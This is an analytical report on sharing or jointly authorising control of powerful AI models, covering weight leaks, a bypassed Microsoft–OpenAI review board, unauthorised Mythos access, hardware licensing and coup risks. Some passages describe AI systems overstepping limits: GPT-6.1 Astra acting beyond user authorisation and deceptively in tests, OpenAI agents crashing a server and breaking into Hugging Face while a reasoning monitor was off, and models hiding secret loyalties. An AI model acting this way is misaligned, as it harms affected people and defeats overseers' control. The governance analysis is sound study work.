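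Unlike stolen money, copied model weights cannot be recovered by changing a ledger. The pauses after the Neutron attack kept about four-fifths of the money from the attacker, but if holders tracked down and deleted four of five stolen copies of a model, the thief would still have a complete one.

An emergency council could still shut down a model that the holders host themselves, or cancel a release that has passed a vote but has not yet taken effect. Compound's two-day wait left enough time to stop a transfer of money that was already widely disputed. Holders of a model would probably want a wait of weeks, because they would have to repeat the safety tests. Nobody should be able to decrypt the weights until the wait is over.

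## AI models whose control or access was shared

Nobody seems to have released or withheld a powerful AI model by token vote or with a split key. But developers have shared control or access in simpler ways, such as handing out copies, agreeing to joint reviews or letting selected customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. The table lists the closest cases and one in which a company decided alone.

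| Case | What other parties had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Copies | Someone published the weights |
| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | Copies | A customer's employee published the weights |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | A copy and seats on a joint review board | One partner reportedly tested the model without the board's approval |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | A veto over each customer | The launch faced a delay |
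| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access | Outsiders reportedly used the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No known say in the decision | The developer scrapped the release |

### Copies that leaked

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers, approving applications case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked some websites to take copies down, but it couldn't recall the files. Within days a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

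Every approved researcher had a full copy under licence, so in practice any one of them could release the model. Meta later said that more than 100,000 people had asked for access. Suppose it had approved 1,000 of them by early March, and each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting the weights. The chance that at least one would do so is 63%. To reduce that to 5%, Meta would have had to select 1,000 people who each had about a one-in-20,000 chance of posting them.

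The leak was unilateral, but it is less clear that it was wrong. In June, two US senators complained that Meta had taken too little care to prevent misuse, but many researchers valued being able to study the model. Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone in July, so the leak mostly brought wide access forward by a few months, though leaking a much more dangerous model could do far more harm.

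In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from Mistral, a French AI company, under the name Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The customer itself had presumably not decided to publish the model. If a developer gives copies of a model to five companies, each person at those companies who can copy the files could therefore release it alone.

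Mensch also said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show whose copy it was. Watermarking may deter people who expect to be caught, but it doesn't get leaked weights back.

Another leak followed in July 2024, when what appeared to be the largest version of Llama 3.1 circulated online about a day before Meta published it. Since then, no approved recipient seems to have publicly leaked a leading closed model's weights. That isn't strong evidence that recipients have become more careful, because developers now seldom give such weights to large numbers of outsiders. Instead, they either publish the weights or keep them on their own servers and those of a few partners. Weights could also be stolen without the public finding out.

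### A joint board, and a partner with a copy

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and uses its models in many products. Microsoft's policy document for the UK AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023) describes how the two companies shared decisions about deployment. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that reached one went to a joint Deployment Safety Board before it was first released or used in a product. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and had applied them to several models, including GPT-4. Their staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and Microsoft then carried out its own safety review.

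This resembles a unanimity rule with two holders, although Microsoft's description of the board included no voting rule and no penalty for a company that went ahead anyway. Microsoft also did not need the board to run a model. A few teams at Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lokmat Times carried in an agency summary.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. Their investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the test at a directors' meeting, and Tasha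 McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally afterwards.

The test also came up in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from a witness named Campbell that the deployment in India came before the joint board had reviewed it. The article also describes the deployment as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors increasingly doubted whether they had meaningful oversight of the company's commercial arm.

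*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an earlier account that summarises part of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Altman failed to tell the directors about the test. It adds that he told them the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. These accounts may rely on some of the same former directors, so they may not be fully independent.

Microsoft's public account of its tests in India changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" there in late 2020. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, later told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, the company confirmed after the *New Yorker* article came out that they had involved GPT-4. This settles which model Microsoft used, but it is not in itself an admission that the company lacked clearance.

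The Decoder reports that OpenAI's later directors replied to McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, by citing a law firm's review of more than 30,000 documents. The review found that safety concerns had not made a change of management necessary. That is a broader question than whether Microsoft bypassed the joint board, and Altman could have deserved to keep his job even if it had.

The test doesn't seem to have caused serious harm, and Microsoft could switch the model off at any time. But some people in India had disturbing conversations with Bing's chatbot. It told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and Fortune (2023) dates a complaint to 23 November 2022. It isn't clear whether GPT-4 or an older model produced these replies. A Microsoft executive first said nobody had complained, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A joint review would have given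 people at a second company a reason to look for the problem, though they might not have predicted it.

If the reports are right, the two companies had agreed to require the board's approval, but Microsoft could act alone because it had its own copy of the weights. Requiring both companies' keys to unlock the weights would have made that harder.

The companies also had to agree on which models the board should see. Windows Central describes a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Altman reportedly said that OpenAI's legal team thought the model did not need the joint board's review, but the company's lead counsel contradicted him. Whoever decides that a model needs no review can bypass a veto, as the crews at Minot did by mistake.

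### A government that approved customers

In June 2026 the US government gained a veto over who could use GPT-5.6 during its preview. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). The White House wanted safety checks before a wider launch.

Unlike Microsoft, the government could refuse customers without a copy of the model, so involving it did not add another party that could publish the weights. The government's approval is a useful second check as long as it doesn't rely on the same background check as OpenAI's. However, safe customers have to wait, and some may never get access. A government could also favour companies it likes, which is a reason to require it to explain its refusals.

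### Selected users of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model first, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The project had twelve named launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Apple and Google, and gave access to around 40 more organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). No public account suggests that the partners got the weights.

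On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped them.

Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. If Bloomberg's account is right, the safeguard failed at the vendor, and the group used the model for about two weeks before the public heard about the access.

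The outsiders described themselves as curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. They had access to the model but no copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out once it knew where they were getting in. Meta could not do this to people who had downloaded LLaMA. But Anthropic could not take back anything the outsiders had already learned from Mythos, such as a weakness in a widely used program.

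*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security officer at another company, who thought such a leak was bound to happen. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access, and argued that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. His argument is arithmetically sound. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

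No public evidence shows that a state got in. Lindner also said that if a random online group had got in, China must have too, but that doesn't follow. Although a state has better hackers than a Discord group, this group had help from an insider.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

Anthropic accepted this risk because defenders who get a model first can repair their software before attackers can use the same model against it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in *The Oracle's Gambit*, using a mathematical game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker.

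The laboratory chooses how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker, who keeps using the previous model until then. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Once a repair is out, the attacker can also learn from it.

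At the success rates Landolt and colleagues estimate, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs an average of 7.1 weeks to prepare an attack on a single flaw, while a defender with the same model needs 10.2 weeks to issue a patch. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 11.7 weeks, so on average the patch comes out first.

This is why giving everyone a better model at once hardly helps the defender in the game. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale. The defender's total loss barely fell, from 13.8 units to 13.2, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on unrepaired systems.

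Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It reduces the defender's loss by 3.48 units compared with immediate release to everyone, and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.27. When they randomly varied the success rates in a version of the game with one flaw instead of two, some head start was best in 95% of trials, but the best length was usually about 12 weeks. The game therefore supports a delay more strongly than it supports any particular length.

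The success rates are the weakest part of the calculation. Landolt and colleagues got them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five different security experts who read each model's test results. Five personas of one model probably share many errors, much like Li and Hai's AI committees. Landolt and colleagues also chose a value for the cost of delaying a release, since no public data on it exist.

The game also assumes that the attacker gets no early access. The incident with the vendor suggests that this is optimistic, but a simple extension of the game shows that a head start can still be worthwhile despite some risk of leaks. Landolt and colleagues deduct 0.05 units from the laboratory's payoff for each week of delay, or 1.2 units for 24 weeks, which leaves a net gain of 2.28 units if nothing leaks. If the model leaks to all attackers on the first day, the defender gains nothing and the laboratory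 still loses the 1.2 units. On these figures, a head start is better than immediate release unless the chance of such a leak exceeds about 66%.

With 50 partners and a 1% chance of a leak from each, the expected net gain falls from 2.28 units to about 0.9, and with more than about 105 such partners it would disappear. In reality, a leak to a few curious people would do much less damage than a leak to every attacker, and additional partners would also repair more software. The game has only one defender, so it can't show when an additional partner stops being worth the risk. A developer could still use the same reasoning to give access first to the organisations whose software the most people rely on, and to leave out those that would repair little.

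Some evidence from outside the game also suggests that early access gives defenders a head start. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But nobody knows how many of those weaknesses attackers would otherwise have found and used. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting weaknesses, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

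The actual head start was much shorter than 24 weeks. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so attackers probably gained less from the launch than they do in the game.

### A company that stopped its own release

OpenAI alone decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. In safety tests, the model acted beyond what users had authorised and sometimes behaved deceptively, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Tests Raise Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards, Reuters reported. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

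This example shows that a single company won't always release a profitable model. But it provides little evidence about whether a group would have done better, because in the earlier calculations a single holder and a group with a 3-of-5 rule both usually keep a harmful model private.

OpenAI may not have been the only holder of the model. Microsoft (2026) said in February that it still had an exclusive licence and access to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models. If that access covered the weights of an unreleased model and the terms had not changed by September, OpenAI's decision kept the model private only because Microsoft did not release it either.

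OpenAI's non-profit has a Safety and Security Committee that can overrule the company's management. It can require safety measures and halt releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back. It isn't clear whether the committee had any part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

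Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the non-profit who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had staff for oversight. Even a committee with a real veto can depend on the company for nearly all its information. These concerns are fair, though they come from an organisation that opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

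OpenAI had been much slower to stop suspicious activity by its AI agents earlier in 2026. On 27 June its staff linked the activity to one of the company's tests but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI resumed such tests on 7 July, after the agents had crashed an internal server. The agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week after the attack, when Hugging Face had already made it public. A safeguard that monitors the models' written reasoning had not been running during these tests.

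In this case the agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody outside the company could pause them. A second organisation with that power might have stopped the tests in June, but only if somebody had told it about the warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, it is unclear whether anyone told even the company's own committee.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

The number of these cases is misleading because they became public for different reasons. A leak of weights becomes known because people have to be able to find the files. When a board is bypassed, that can stay secret for years, and Microsoft took more than three years to confirm that it had tested GPT-4 in India. A company may announce that it stopped a dangerous release, because this makes it look responsible, but it has less reason to announce that it nearly went ahead with one.

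Suppose five of 100 arrangements with shared copies fail through leaks, and five of 100 joint boards are bypassed. If all five leaks become public but only one of the bypasses does, shared copies will look five times as dangerous as joint boards, even though the failure rates are the same.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the rule. Meta gave LLaMA to many researchers, while OpenAI shared its models with one large investor. Mythos Preview was more dangerous than LLaMA and attracted people who look for unreleased models. Three of the six cases in the table involve OpenAI, so they may reflect that company's habits more than any general effect of sharing control.

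A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. If the reports about India are right, an agreement to review deployments jointly does not always restrain a partner with its own copy. The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu also show that careful approval of recipients can fail. These cases and the arithmetic of the any-one rule, which doesn't depend on them, together make a reasonably strong argument against giving many people full copies of a dangerous model.

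The evidence on joint boards is much weaker, because outsiders don't know how many deployments the Microsoft–OpenAI board reviewed or refused. Even if we knew that one of exactly ten deployments had bypassed the board, the underlying rate of such failures could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 45%.

Companies could supply some of the missing numbers without revealing anything dangerous. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its committee has halted or delayed releases. Microsoft and OpenAI could disclose the same for their joint board, along with every deployment that should have gone to the board but did not. They would also need to count the board's requests for more information, because a developer that expects a refusal may delay or withdraw a model before any vote, and so a board that works well might never refuse anything.

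## Proposals for joint authorisation, and the risk of a single holder

Several researchers have proposed enforcing a k-of-n rule on AI through the chips that train and run the largest models. A partner like Microsoft could then hold a model in its own data centre but be unable to run it until the other holders agreed. These proposals are design studies and arguments. Nobody has operated any of them at the proposed scale, so there is no record of how often they fail.

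### What the signatures would authorise

Chips are an attractive place for a lock because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by their readiness as of April 2026: currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) and speculative (an idea with no clear route to building it). The four designs below all fall into the last two categories, at least in the form joint authorisation would need.

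| Design | What the holders authorise | Who signs | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty control of chips | One training run | Every party named in advance | Speculative |
| Operating licences | Use of certain chips for a limited time | Any, a majority or all of a group of governments | Requires R&D |
| Rules built into chips | New rules for all the chips | A few major states, or a large majority of states | Requires R&D |
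| Locked weights | Which devices may run a model, and how | Whoever controls the devices' rules | Requires R&D |

The ratings in the table describe the hardware. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several governments would share the power to switch chips off, so the joint versions are probably less mature than the table suggests.

Multiparty control is the proposal closest to a start switch that needs several keys. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that begin a job only after every party has signed it cryptographically. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys. The paper compares this arrangement to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that take more than one authorised person to open, and says that multiparty control may be justified only in extreme scenarios. Ansari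 found no prototype and lists basic open questions, such as who chooses the signers and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also leaves open whether users, safety researchers, investors or affected communities should have a say, and how much.

Approving a training run is also different from approving a release. After the run, the developer has the weights and could publish them without asking anybody, unless a second safeguard prevents it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes separate legal checkpoints for the two decisions. A regulator would approve large training runs beforehand and later decide whether the developer may deploy the model. These checkpoints need no new chips, but a law can only punish a developer who ignores it.

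An operating licence is a signed digital permit that expires. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes and opposes a version in which a chip performs a set number of calculations and then needs a new licence from its manufacturer or a third party, such as the US government. Ansari reports that in this design an expired licence would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes putting thousands of small circuits on each chip, each checking for a valid licence, so that disabling one would achieve little.

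In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider licences that would need signatures from any one government in a group, a majority of them, or all of them. A licence could cover all use of a chip, or only risky work such as a very large training run.

Their main proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, goes further. A tamper-proof case would enclose each AI chip with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could enforce rules, such as blocking the training of any model above a certain size unless it passes a safety test. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), it would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance signed them. The rules would normally be the same for everyone, unlike a licence, which can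 single out one owner's chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign each new rule. This makes it hard for one state to impose rules that serve its own interests. But the state most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules are, since it can veto any new restriction. Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement in which the first rules forbid most large jobs and states then agree on exceptions. They think states might accept this after a major accident.

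Locked weights would keep the model inside secure enclaves, on approved devices that run it only with its safeguards in place. A university could then use the model in its own building without having a file it could publish. Some of the technology exists, such as the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chip, but Ansari reports that such modes did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which rules out training a leading model.

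These designs would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on the new chips. If work began in December 2026, that would happen between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might be able to separate those parts from the chip more easily. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

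### If anyone can copy the weights

All four designs control a model only as long as no holder can extract usable weights. Anyone who did could run the model on ordinary chips, which don't require signatures, so any one holder could again release the model alone.

Whoever decrypts a model's weights for an approved use can keep them afterwards, whereas a coin in a multisig wallet can't be kept once it is spent. The holders of a model would therefore have to approve only uses that produce an answer or a test result without handing over the weights.

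Aarne and Petrie point out that extracting a model may take only one compromised device, whereas secretly training a large model would take many. A single compromised device is much harder to catch by inspection. One safeguard they propose is to examine a random one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. Inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if a saboteur had tampered with 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if the saboteur had tampered with one.

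The risk also grows with the number of devices that run the model. If each device independently has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10% with 10,000 devices and 63% with 100,000. Adding key holders would not reduce this risk, but it would help to keep the model on fewer devices, especially in buildings that the holders inspect together.

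Ansari argues that hardware can't be completely tamper-proof against a state, and that the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. That is a sensible standard for rules about training, because violators would need many chips and inspectors might catch them before training finished. But it is much less reassuring for locked weights, since inspectors might discover a broken seal only after someone had taken a copy.

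Ordinary security matters just as much. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal staff. Below that level, a company's weights could be stolen before anybody locked them.

Even perfect locks would not prevent imitation. Ansari describes how a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one with comparable abilities. A holder with extensive access to a locked model might be able to do the same, and the other holders would have no say over the smaller model.

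### The danger of one holder

A single company has fewer places to guard and no partners who might publish its model. But its leaders could use the model to take power for themselves without releasing it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a very small group seize a government. People attempting this have always needed soldiers, officials and other supporters, any of whom might refuse, but they might no longer need that cooperation once AI can do these jobs. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its models, which might pass every security test and end up controlling military robots. Or a few people with exclusive access to AI that far surpasses humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could use it to gain enough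 power to stage a coup.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a similar hypothetical, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. A rule that covered only release would not stop them. A joint rule would also have to cover internal use, which means many more decisions and probably more routine approvals.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

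Parties can share a model without sharing its weights. If five parties each held a full copy, no single holder would have exclusive access, and the other four could use their copies to defend themselves. But any of the five could also publish the model. Locked weights could in principle avoid this trade-off by letting all five use the model without being able to copy it. Petrie and colleagues suggest such an arrangement for rival states, in which the leading state could give another permanent, private use of its model on protected devices without letting the recipient modify it or pass it on.

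Requiring several approvals would reduce the danger further if the holders were independent. Suppose each of five holders has a 1% chance of being willing to help with a coup. If a dangerous use takes three approvals, the chance that at least three are willing is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single holder. But if a president who also has a 1% chance of being willing appoints three of the five, and they do as they are told, the chance is at least 1% again.

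Signatures offer little protection against a model's secret loyalties, because honest holders would approve the model if it had passed its tests. Finding a secret loyalty takes an audit by people with deep access to the model and its training, which may be a reason to give outside auditors more access than the other holders have.

A group also has to be able to recover if some of its members turn against it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) discusses how governments have divided their armed forces to make coups harder. It argues that dividing control of computing in the same way helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, a group might have a shutdown procedure, a backup model and an independent monitoring system, but run all three through one cloud provider. The provider's managers could then disable all three, no matter how many organisations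 held keys.

### Using chips to coerce other countries

Controls on chips could themselves create a dangerous single holder. If one government issued all the licences, it could threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this political problem a bigger obstacle to remote shut-off than the engineering.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running. A country would then lose the use of its chips only if all of those states refused. This would largely prevent coercion, but because any one state could grant permission, the most lenient could license a dangerous training run that all the others opposed.

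| Signatures needed for a licence | Who can cut off a country's chips | Who can permit a dangerous training run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five states | All five together | Any one |
| Any three | Any three | Any three |
| All five | Any one | All five together |

Suppose each of the five states independently has a 10% chance of refusing a licence for political reasons. The country's chance of losing its chips is 41% if all five must sign, 0.9% if three must sign, and 0.001% if one signature is enough.

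It would make sense to set different thresholds for different work. One signature could keep chips running for ordinary purposes, while a very large training run could require three or more. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips should always allow some computing without a licence, such as small jobs or the use of models that authorities have confirmed to be safe. A licensing group could then stop a country from training new models without shutting down the services its hospitals depend on. Building these permanent permissions into the first versions would be hard, though, because nobody could reliably repair a mistake in them.

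Majority rules have a political difficulty too. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to worry that the others will combine against them, for instance to force a leading country to share its technology. Each would probably insist on enough votes to block a decision alone. If a decision needed seven of nine votes, blocking it would take three, so at most three states could have a veto.

### Emergencies and deadlock

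A group responds more slowly than a single holder in an emergency, and licences make this worse. Petrie and colleagues explain that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to let its licence expire, because an uncooperative owner could block any shutdown message. If licences lasted three months and the other holders found a dangerous fault at a random moment, they would wait 45 days on average for the licence to expire.

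Daily licences would cut the wait to a day at most, but the signers would have to be available every day. If each of five signers is independently unavailable on 5% of days, work would stop on about 0.1% of days under a 3-of-5 rule and 23% under a 5-of-5 rule. Short licences therefore suit a majority rule much better than unanimity.

A cooperative owner can switch the model off immediately, and a small emergency council like those of some DAOs could have the authority to order a shutdown. Emergencies that require a group to start something are harder to handle. If attackers were exploiting a new weakness in hospital software, a single company could immediately use its best model to help fix it. Joint holders could approve some defensive uses in advance, but they can't foresee every emergency, so a single holder keeps some advantage in these cases.

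Deadlock is another danger when rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips should stop working unless they receive updated rules every few months, so that owners can't stay on an old version. But if every state must sign the update, any one state could demand concessions from the rest by refusing. They propose letting a majority extend the existing rules while negotiations continue, so that a disagreement leaves those rules in place instead of shutting down the chips. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because if only three states sign, two can still combine to threaten the third.

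Worse, a state could discover how to escape the rules on its own chips and then veto the repair. Everyone else would remain bound by rules that it could ignore. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to major states.

Partly for this reason, they lean towards agreements in which the chips only verify what each country is doing and don't enforce anything. If one country is caught cheating, the others can respond immediately, without first freeing their own chips from the rules. This is a significant concession from two of flexHEGs' developers, and it suggests that the strongest form of joint authorisation may be less stable than mutual inspection, at least between rival states. This may not hold for companies within one country, where a court can settle a dispute.

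### Responsibility and security

When a company releases a harmful model on its own, it is clearly to blame, but if five parties signed off on the release, each can blame the other four. The laboratory experiments also suggest that people take less care when they share responsibility. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* claims instead that requiring several people to unlock a nuclear weapon increases accountability, but it offers no evidence for this. Both could be true, since requiring joint approval can leave a clear record of who approved what while making each person feel less responsible.

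Separate signatures record approvals, but refusals are harder to document. Petrie and colleagues note that a licence itself proves that a government issued it, but proving that a government has not issued one is technically harder. A group could publish every request and each holder's reasons, and make one named holder responsible for the safety assessment.

Signers can also fairly deny responsibility if they never saw the important facts, but a developer may not want to show a rival or a foreign government how it trains its models. The same paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a training run stays below an agreed size. Proving that a model is safe would be much harder, because people don't yet agree on a precise definition of safety that a computer could check.

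Shared control also adds targets for attackers, who could go after the signers, the devices or the shut-off mechanism. The same paper warns that criminals or a misaligned AI system could use a remote shut-off to disable computers that people rely on. Every chip could also contain the same flaw.

Aarne and Petrie propose a defence for two blocs that distrust each other. Each would design and make its own security processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock itself whenever the two disagreed, so a flaw hidden in one bloc's processor would not be enough to get around the rules. They guess this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Using two processors would also make accidental shutdowns more common, since a fault in either would stop the chip. Both blocs would still have to trust the case around the processors, which might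 mean putting one bloc's case inside the other's.

### Rivals who are refused a share

A country or company that is refused a share may build its own model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a powerful model whose weights a Chinese company published in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chip exports. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. The restrictions failed to prevent a strong rival, but the example doesn't show that they caused the company to build one, or how much sooner it would have done so with unlimited chips.

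One answer is to make joining worthwhile. Belfield proposes allowing only countries with certified safety regulation to import the most advanced chips, and suggests that the United States and its allies could train the largest models jointly. Locked weights would add another incentive, because members could use the best model without building it. Both incentives depend on a few companies continuing to dominate chip manufacturing, and Ansari warns that this dominance may last about as long as it takes to develop the hardware.

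Aarne and Petrie also calculate when two rival blocs would keep to an agreement. In a simplified version, keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The bloc that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Breaking it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A bloc therefore does better to keep the agreement if it thinks a race has more than about an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe. Their own model gives roughly 10%.

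The result depends heavily on how much each bloc values winning. If winning is worth 3 instead of 1.5, a bloc should stay only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 56%. The model also has only two players. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no state could make leading chips on its own, which would slow any state that wanted to leave. But if several states gain that ability, the one that worries least about a catastrophe could restart the race for all of them.
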